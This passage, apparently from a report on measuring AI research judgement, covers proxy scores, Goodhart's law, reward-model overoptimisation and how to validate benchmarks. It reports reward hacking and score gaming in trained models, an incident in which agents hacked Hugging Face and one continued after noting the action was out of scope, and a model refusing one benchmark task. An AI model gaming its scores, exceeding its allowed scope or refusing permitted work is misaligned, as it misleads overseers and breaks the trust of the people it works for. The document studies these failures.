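Eleven reviewers then rated 192 documents, half of them 2026 papers and half AI proposals, without knowing their source. The table compares these ratings with how well each model's ideas matched the field's, averaged over the four areas. The matching figures come from one of four set-ups, in which the models could read one another's proposals.

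| Model | Idea matching | Reviewers' overall rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |

Matching puts the models in almost exactly the reverse order of the reviewers' ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.94. This may be because weaker models write more generic proposals, which overlap with more papers. But the reviewers saw only about 16 proposals from each model, so the order of models with similar ratings is uncertain.

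Reviewers rated individual proposals slightly higher when they matched a 2026 paper, with an average of 39.2 compared with 37.9 for those that didn't, and also thought them more likely to succeed. A measure can therefore be mildly useful for judging single ideas and still be bad at ranking the models that wrote them.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that "High matching does not by itself imply higher research quality". Their reviewers gave the 2026 papers an average rating of 49.5 and the AI proposals 38.5. However, the reviewers correctly identified 86 per cent of the AI proposals as AI-written, so a dislike of AI writing could have affected their ratings. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the reviewers could only predict whether they would succeed.

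### Journals and citations

Models can learn to predict a field's judgements quite well if they have enough examples. Gong and colleagues trained language models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a paper. The models' only input was a short pitch with the paper's research question and theory.

In management research, the best of the trained models was right for 59.2 per cent of 120 pitches, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Frontier models without this training averaged 31.1 per cent. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6 per cent by majority vote, but this figure excludes 31 pitches on which the vote was tied.

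The trained model had seen 4,479 examples of pitches paired with journal tiers, and the experts had not. It was therefore better at predicting where papers appear, but the test can't show that it judged research better. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of true quality.

This reference also changes over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on the new papers, while the same design trained on recent papers scored 58.3 per cent. The model trained on older papers predicted the top tier about 50 per cent too often, which the researchers attribute to rising standards at the best journals.

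Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They trained models to pick which of two papers from the same field and period had many more citations. Their best model was right on 82.7 per cent of 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent without this training, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The trained model also did well on measures it had not trained on. It picked the paper with the higher peer-review score in 88.5 per cent of pairs, and the one with more online attention in 86.3 per cent. Citations, review scores and online attention may all partly reflect quality, but papers on fashionable topics could also score higher on all three. Training still helped when Tong and colleagues compared papers on similar topics, so fashion is unlikely to explain everything. They acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure, since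 some important papers attract few at first.

*Citation velocity*, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, is a variation on this measure. Baig and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, TastyBench, that uses it. A paper may gather citations quickly because it unblocked other people's work or just because it is in a crowded field.

### Predicting which idea works better

Some studies use experimental results instead of these judgements. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of ideas that a conference paper had tested on the same benchmarks, such as two methods for getting past a model's safeguards. The model being evaluated read descriptions of both ideas without the results and predicted which one did better on more benchmarks.

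They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. The trained model was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs, while untrained models did no better than guessing. The researchers then asked experts in language processing to judge 45 of these pairs, with five experts on each pair.

| Judge | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
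| Trained system | 64.4% |

The comparison is small. The system was right on 29 pairs and the experts' majority on 22, so a few different pairs could have changed the gap a lot. The "best experts" also have an advantage, because the researchers chose them by their scores on the same pairs.

For these experts, we can compare agreement with results on the same questions, which is rarely possible. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1 per cent of the time. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would score 69 per cent. The experts therefore agreed a little more than chance, but their majority predicted results no better than chance. A model trained to match that majority would have learned almost nothing about which idea worked.

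A much smaller model can also learn this task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs from public leaderboards, which list the scores of different methods on the same test. The model picked the better method in 77.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5.

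The leaderboard scores come from different papers, so a method may score higher because its authors used a larger model or tuned it more carefully. Wen and colleagues avoided this by comparing only ideas tested in the same paper. Mule and colleagues also drew their training and test ideas from the same years, so their main test partly measures knowledge of that period's methods rather than the ability to predict future results. They report that the model's ability carried over to newer papers from other fields.

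In both studies, language models wrote the descriptions from finished papers. Even with the results removed, researchers who knew which ideas worked may have described those ideas in more detail in their papers. Both studies also leave out failed ideas that nobody published, which is the selective-labels problem again. Wen and colleagues partly addressed these concerns by testing their system on 35 ideas whose results had never been public, and its accuracy fell to 63.6 per cent.

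### Measuring progress with a limited budget

Besides choosing between written ideas, researchers run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures how efficiently a model does this.

The researchers created eight machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test decides which experiments to run, but a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Human experts work with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill should not affect the comparison. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

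The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. Suppose the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours of computing, and the model reaches the same score after 20. The model needed half as much computing, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The researchers combine the multipliers from different tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another give an overall multiplier of 1.

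Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.30, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers differ greatly from task to task and there were only eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of them. When the researchers excluded that task from all scores, the model's multiplier was 2.25.

The 2.30 is also an indirect comparison with the experts. Once a model passes the expert's final score, further progress doesn't affect its multiplier, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with the older Opus 5.0 and converted the results into human terms. The baseline was demanding, though, because it used the best human attempt at each task, while the model's score averaged several runs. The model's attempts also cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

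The score to beat doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's ideas, so an unusual experiment can earn full credit if it works. But the best strategy on these tasks may be to combine known methods well. The researchers found no new component in any of the 540 final model submissions they examined, or in the human submissions. Models were worse than humans at judging whether a result was significant. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1, a later version of the model that did best on TASTE, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

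### Running every proposed experiment

Whereas TasteVal gives the model its problem, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers and let them choose what to investigate. Each model worked once alone and once as a team, and proposed five small experiments per paper. It set a numerical threshold for each result to pass, estimated the chance of passing, and ranked the five experiments from most to least worthwhile.

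A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, which avoids the selective-labels problem.

The models' forecasts were somewhat informative, with an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the usual pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well. So the reading and searching that went into the proposals did not clearly improve the forecasts.

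The rankings were weaker. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable of its five 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. However, choosing the experiment the model wrote first worked about as well. The model's top-ranked choice did better by an estimated 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15.

Only the forecasts can be checked against measured results. The rankings were compared with the choices of three language models, which picked the most valuable experiment after seeing the outcomes, so this test also measures agreement. Kanke included no human researchers for comparison.

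Even with a measured result, whether an idea passes depends on how someone defines success. In one case, four sets of proposals included nearly the same experiment, and the reviewing models rated all four results as supporting the hypothesis. Three passed with a threshold of a 5 percentage point difference, while the fourth failed with a threshold of 8 points. An evaluator who counted only passes would have penalised the fourth set for its stricter threshold.

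### Choosing between experts and results

The results of TASTE and TasteVal seem to conflict on whether models have caught up with human researchers, but the two tests involved different work and had different top models. On TASTE, where models judge which of two safety proposals other researchers prefer, the best model, Fable 5, was well behind the estimated human level. On TasteVal, where models come up with a series of machine-learning experiments and get feedback after each, the best model was the newer Opus 5.5, which was ahead of the experts.

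Opus 4.8 scored near chance on TASTE, but its multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78), close to that of the best experts. These results don't contradict each other. The model could be better at running experiments than at judging proposals, its preferences could differ from those of ten particular researchers, or frequent feedback could make up for poor first guesses.

The case for expert agreement is strongest when experiments can't give a quick result. Some safety research concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet, so no experiment today can show whether a proposal will prevent harm from them. Experts can still notice that a proposal repeats earlier work, relies on a confused argument or addresses an unimportant problem. A model that predicted their objections well could give researchers useful feedback before they spent months on a project.

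Expert opinion can also change once results are in. Kanke cites a study in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than researchers' ideas. When other researchers carried out the ideas, the models' ideas lost their advantage.

The main objection to tests such as TasteVal is that quick, measurable tasks are themselves a proxy for research. Scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes, and every model is told what it has to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that this may overstate research ability and that they do not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. A model could therefore do very well on these tests despite being poor at choosing what to work on.

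They tested part of this objection by hiding the scoring method from the model on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts could see the scoring method, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would compare with people who couldn't see it either.

An evaluator can sometimes use both kinds of evidence on the same proposal. If two reviewers disagree because one expects a technique to fail on new data, a small experiment might settle the question cheaply. In Kanke's study, having a single model propose five experiments and running all five cost about $15 on average. If the reviewers disagree about how much the problem matters, an experiment won't help, and recording a split opinion is more honest than treating one reviewer's choice as the right answer.

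## What happens when the score is used to select or train

Shortlisting applicants, picking a checkpoint and training a model all favour whatever raises the score, so any of them can induce a gap between the score and the target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

- *Regressional*: selecting for the score also selects for the luck in it. An applicant who matches 85 of a publishing house's 100 past decisions is probably a good judge of books, but probably also guessed right on some doubtful manuscripts.
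- *Extremal*: selection pushes the score into a range where its old relationship with the target no longer holds. If the old editors were right 70 per cent of the time, applicants who match 65 per cent of their decisions may well be better than those who match 55. But nobody can match 95 per cent without repeating many of the editors' mistakes.
- *Causal*: the evaluator intervenes in a way that changes the score but not the skill behind it. Making a Go network larger raised both its agreement and its strength, but adding the previous moves to its input may raise only its agreement.
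- *Adversarial*: people or systems with their own aims act on the score. Applicants who hear about the archive test study the back catalogue.

An online post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the regressional variant is only the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure and is not what Goodhart's law is about. This variant is the easiest of the four to understand, but the size of the error surprises people.

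### Choosing between finalists

Suppose score and skill both follow normal distributions among applicants, with a correlation of 0.6. If we measure each in standard deviations from the average, an applicant's expected skill is 0.6 times their score. The top 1 per cent by score have an average score of 2.67, so their average skill is 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.60.

| Group | Average score | Average skill | Correlation within the group |
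|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 2.38 | 0.17 |

The correlation falls because finalists' scores lie close together. The same range restriction makes a test look weak among people already hired. In the top 1 per cent, the standard deviation is only 0.31 for scores but still 0.82 for skill.

Using the score to pick ten finalists from 1,000 applicants produces a very good shortlist, in which the average finalist is more skilled than about 95 per cent of applicants. But the finalists' scores are a poor guide to which of them are more skilled. If we pick two finalists at random, the one with the higher score is the more skilled about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for two random applicants.

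If the house hires the top scorer, that person's expected skill is about 1.9. If it instead gives the ten finalists a second test, equally good but with independent errors, and hires whoever does best on that test, the expected skill is about 2.3.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional error is the easiest kind to correct, using Bayesian statistics. In our example, the correction multiplies every score by 0.6. This stops the house from expecting too much of its finalists but leaves their order unchanged. The order changes only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, an applicant who matched 80 per cent of 20 decisions should usually rank below one who matched 78 per cent of 200.

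Average skill keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, even though the correlation shrinks. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and prove that, under certain conditions, it occurs when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, even if they are correlated.

### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that 10,000 people apply, and ten of them, of average skill, have obtained the archive's decisions. Those ten score 100 per cent, and everyone else's scores follow the earlier pattern. The top 100 scorers, ten cheats and 90 honest applicants, have an average skill of about 1.46. The top ten are all cheats, with an average skill of zero, so making the shortlist ten times stricter removes the entire benefit of selecting by score.

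Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. Let the score be *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the target and *X* is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the error's tail is heavy enough, then as the cut-off *t* rises,

E[*V* given *U* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*].

As selection gets stricter, the average target value of the selected cases approaches the overall average. The theorem has three assumptions: the error is independent of the target, the target has a finite average, and the error's tail is *subexponential* (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and sufficiently heavier than the target's. A very high score then usually comes from one huge error rather than from good skill combined with moderate luck. If the error is independent but has a thin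 tail, as a normal error does, and the target has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the expected target without limit.

An agreement score can't be strictly heavy-tailed, because it never exceeds 100 per cent. But a few large errors at the top of a bounded scale can do the same damage, as the ten cheats show.

Kwa and colleagues also study language models trained against a learned score. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. This penalty may not help if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed. A model can then raise its average score by about *c* by giving a probability of about *c*/*t* to responses that score at least *t*. As *t* grows, the gain stays at about *c* while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The new model is then almost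 the same as the old one, so a light-tailed target hardly improves.

That result doesn't require independence, but it shows only that such models exist, and training may never produce them. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models (programs that score responses), the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too.

Selecting for the score can also leave the goal less well met than before. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, so selecting for the score drives the goal towards its minimum.

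### Training against a learned score

A reward model usually learns from comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses, so it is a proxy built from past choices. Training a language model against it strongly favors responses that get high scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this pressure does. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against these reward models in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its responses score higher.

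With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score fits these formulas:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a gain of only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

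Independent normal noise in the score can't explain the fall in the target, because with such noise the expected target would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length has stopped helping.

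Later researchers have found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a score based on written criteria as the proxy. In its medical test, true performance peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72 per cent.

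Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the score and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* is well beyond log *M*, more optimisation mostly risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They tested the theory with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge, and the peak gain closely followed √log *M*. This is slow growth. Even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, 500 times as much data raises the theoretical upper limit by less than 40 per cent.

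A reward model that does better on validation tests may not be safer to train against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research on AI judges that reason before they give a score. On validation tasks, these judges consistently beat judges that answer directly, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained models against the judges.

### Proxies that work only near the starting point

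Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this problem into their definition of a proxy. They start from a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A measure is a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the target over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy gives worse results on the target than the base policy did.

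One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The target is a short total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely while the cars behind them stayed stuck on the ramps.

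The table shows results on the target. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale. The last column shows results when a penalty kept the new policy close to the base policy.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy optimised with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
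| Language model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The last column is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its results on the target, which a developer often can't measure. A penalty that limited how much each insulin dose could change did not help, because slightly smaller doses still took simulated patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty that limited how far the overall mix of situations and actions could move worked better.

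Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst target that is consistent with a given correlation. They prove that the improvement on the target, in standard deviations, is at least

*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²).

Here *P* is the gain on the proxy, also in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the mix of cases has moved from the mix under the base policy.

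To apply this to hiring, we take random choice among all applicants as the base policy. Selecting the top fraction *f* gives χ² = 1/*f* − 1, which is 9 for the top 10 per cent and 99 for the top 1 per cent. The first term, *rP*, is the gain we calculated for the finalists. The second is the most that badly placed errors could subtract from that gain.

With a correlation of 0.9 and normal scores, selecting the top 10 per cent guarantees an improvement of at least 1.58 − 1.06 = 0.52 standard deviations. For the top 1 per cent, the lower bound is 2.40 − 4.18 = −1.78, so an improvement isn't guaranteed. With a correlation of 0.6, no cut-off guarantees an improvement. The actual result is usually much better than the worst case, but a correlation measured on ordinary applicants can't rule that case out. The bound also doesn't apply to actions that the base policy never takes.

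### Copying a stronger model

Training can also use imitation directly. In 2023 many developers trained open language models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the copies were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such copies in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowd workers who did not know which model had written each answer rated about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

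Tests with known answers gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations and 15 after it. ChatGPT scored 31.

The copies had mainly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model before imitation training did so 13 per cent of the time, and the model with the most imitation data did so 81 per cent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 per cent of the time, so the copy had little room to come closer. It also adopted an authoritative tone, which may have hidden its factual errors from the raters.

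Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test raised the score from 20 to 27. The researchers thought broad imitation would need far more data or a stronger starting model.

Later work has shown that distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) can pass on more than style. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model, and these models did very well on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had kept only the solutions that reached correct answers, so the smaller models were copying choices already selected for their outcomes.

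Without such a filter, a system can still raise its score by matching, without getting better at the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a changed prompt led a system to mimic wording, which raised its "rationale alignment" from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent but did not improve its precision in identifying defects.

### When those judged adapt

Applicants who learn what a screener favours can change their CVs to suit it. Suppose this adds to each score an amount that is unrelated to skill and varies as much as the original scores. In the finalists example, the correlation between score and skill falls from 0.6 to 0.6/√2 = 0.42, and the average skill of the top-scoring 1 per cent falls from 1.60 to 1.13.

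If every applicant's score rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, so the damage depends on how much applicants differ in their knowledge of the screener and their willingness to tailor an application. Applicants' efforts to raise their scores can even help if the easiest way to do so is to learn something useful for the job. A firm can look for damage by comparing how well scores predicted performance before and after the criteria became widely known.

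Paying people for a score creates another problem, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly invented story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Similarly, if a firm paid recruiters for agreeing with a senior panel, those who could choose which applications to assess might take the obvious ones. Their agreement would then rise without any improvement in their judgement.

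AI systems can adapt too. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing a task. One agent wrote in its reasoning log that this was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu attributes this behavior to training on narrow measures such as task completion and user approval. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one incident which part of the training was responsible.

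### When a score survives pressure

Optimizing a flawed score does not always make the target rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a score that equals the target plus the same constant in every case, which ranks everything correctly however strongly it is optimized. The paper cites an analysis in which the target could also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

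A score is likely to keep working under pressure when four conditions hold.

- Its errors are moderate in size and unrelated to the target. Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice for reward models, so this needs checking.
- Selection stays among the kinds of case on which someone has compared the score with results.
- Improving on the target is the cheapest way to raise the score.
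- A learned score has enough data behind it for the amount of optimisation.

Agreement with experts comes closest to meeting these conditions when an evaluator uses it to pick one of a few similar systems, all weaker than the experts. It is a poor choice for long training runs because, as a system approaches the experts' level, raising the score depends increasingly on copying their errors.

### Warning signs

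The clearest sign of trouble is a score that improves while outcomes do not. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points after it was trained on a proxy. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only four changed the other way. Meanwhile, its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

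A small outcome test could have revealed this early. By step 45 of 476, the proxy score had risen sharply, while accuracy on 84 separate examples had fallen from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent.

Reading the cases with the most extreme scores also helps, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends doing during training. In the leaked archive example, ten perfect scores would have looked suspicious long before anyone had sales figures.

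Another sign is that choices become less varied. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells how a language model was trained with a reward model that gave high scores to descriptions of wedding parties. The language model learned to steer its text towards a wedding, whatever the prompt. In hiring, the equivalent would be a screener that picks candidates from fewer universities each year.

Variety can also shrink because a system makes fewer mistakes, as with the chess networks that played better at a low sampling temperature. A firm whose shortlists have narrowed can give trial jobs to some of the applicants its screener now rejects, to find out whether the screener is making fewer mistakes or turning away good candidates.

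## Choosing and validating a better measure

Any measure that replaces agreement will probably be a proxy too, and it can fail in the same ways. The procedure has seven steps. The first two need little more than thought, but an evaluator who skips them may collect the wrong data in the third, which is usually the most expensive step.

### Step 1: state the target and the decision

"Good at picking books" is too vague to check. The publishing house could instead have an editor pick 20 books from 1,000 manuscripts and count the copies sold within five years. Writing down such a specific target also exposes disagreements early, since a colleague who cares more about literary prizes will object.

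The evaluator should also write down what decision the measure will inform. The house needs only a rough ranking to reject the weakest half of applicants, but choosing one editor from five finalists requires a measure that separates good editors from very good ones. If the house plans to pay or train people based on their scores, the measure must also remain valid when people try to raise those scores.

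*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Employers look for criterion validity, a score's correlation with job performance, which is one kind of evidence for construct validity.

Builders of AI benchmarks often neglect construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then reviewed those papers.

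| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". These percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52.

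Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Keep other abilities, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose test items that represent the whole task.
4. State the limits of any reused data.
5. Check for *contamination*, which means that test items have leaked into a model's training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
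7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

The third is easy to get wrong. People take the AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The recommendations would improve most benchmarks, but they don't go far enough for an evaluator who has to make a decision. They include explaining why a benchmark is relevant to real use, which a builder could do without comparing scores with results from that use.

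### Step 2: list the candidates

Six kinds of measure are worth considering. Their costs vary between fields, so the table gives only a typical order.

| Measure | Cost | Delay | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Very low | Minutes | Rewards copied errors and penalises improvements |
| Agreement weighted by stakes | Low | Minutes | Still treats every reference choice as right |
| Regret against a strong judge | Low, if a judge exists | Minutes to days | Includes the judge's own errors |
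| Outcome prediction | Moderate | Minutes, if past outcomes are on file | Lacks outcomes for rejected cases |
| Closed-loop trial | Moderate to high | Hours to weeks | The trial may differ from real use |
| Realised outcome | High | Weeks to years | Luck, and no result for choices nobody acted on |

Plain agreement is the right choice when imitation is the goal, and it can be good enough for weeding out beginners. Weighting it by stakes means giving case *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for how much the choice matters:

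*A*_w = Σ *w*ᵢ × match(*d*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ.

This helps only a little. In the example of 1,000 chess positions, giving ties no weight and every other position equal weight raises the flawless player's score from 60 to 62.5 per cent and leaves the imitator's at 75 per cent. The weights remove the penalty for harmless differences, but the imitator still gets credit for copying the expert's errors.

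Regret is better when a judge is clearly stronger than everyone being tested, as in chess. In hiring and research no such judge exists, and a regret score may only measure agreement with another fallible opinion. Outcome prediction suits fields with many recorded results. It tests whether a system can tell which cases will turn out well, which is only part of choosing well when each choice affects the next.

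A closed-loop trial usually works best when an evaluator can easily run and reset the task, as with a copy of a website. TasteVal's compute multiplier comes from such a trial. Actual outcomes are closest to what the evaluator wants to measure, but they often arrive too slowly, or there are too few of them, for everyday use. Most evaluators will therefore need a quick measure for routine decisions and a slower one to check the quick one against.

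### Step 3: collect outcomes, including for rejected cases

The quick measure needs to be checked against results, which should include results for cases that the reference choices rejected. Otherwise, the selective-labels problem makes it impossible to tell whether a departure from the reference choices was good or bad.

As with trial hires, the simplest approach is to act on a random sample of rejected cases, mostly those where the candidate measure and the reference disagree. A few should be cases that both rejected, because the evaluator can find a weakness the two share only by checking those. The evaluator also has to record each case's chance of selection in order to weight the results. If a publisher publishes 20 of 60 manuscripts from one group and 10 of 840 from another, each book in the first group represents three manuscripts and each in the second represents 84.

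When real outcomes are expensive to collect, a cheaper automated judge can make the estimate from a small sample more precise. Suppose the judge rates 62 per cent of 2,000 choices as good, and the evaluator obtains real outcomes for a random 200 of them. The judge rated 120 of the 200 as good, but 18 of those turned out bad and 2 of the other 80 turned out good, so 104 were good. The judge overstated the number of good choices by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 62 − 8 = 54 per cent.

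The standard error of this estimate is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 points using the 200 outcomes alone. Without the judge, the evaluator would need more than 400 outcomes to be equally precise. The gain depends on the judge's accuracy, and most of it would have disappeared if the judge had been wrong about 40 of the 200 cases instead of 20.

### Step 4: compare rankings where the decision falls

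The next step is to check whether the quick measure ranks whole systems or people correctly. A single correlation can be misleading, as an invented example with eight systems shows. Rank 8 is the best.

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The rank correlation depends on the differences *d* between the two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, so

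ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 120/504 = 0.76.

Many evaluators would accept a correlation of 0.76, and the score perfectly separates the better four systems from the worse four. But among the better four, the correlation is −1. Someone who deploys the top scorer gets E, the fourth-best system, while the best system, H, has the lowest score of the four.

The decision in step 1 matters because the score is excellent for making a shortlist but worse than chance at picking the winner. Four systems are too few to prove that a score reverses the true order, because a random ranking would do the same one time in 24. An evaluator who saw this pattern should test more systems near the top before trusting or discarding the score.

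Eight systems are too few even for a strong overall correlation. The correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and closed-loop driving came from eight systems. The usual way to find its uncertainty is to convert *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.90 and *n* = 8, *z* is 1.47 and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.59 to 2.35. Converting back gives a correlation between roughly 0.5 and 0.98. The method is only approximate for so few ranks, but the true relationship could clearly be anything from mediocre to nearly perfect.

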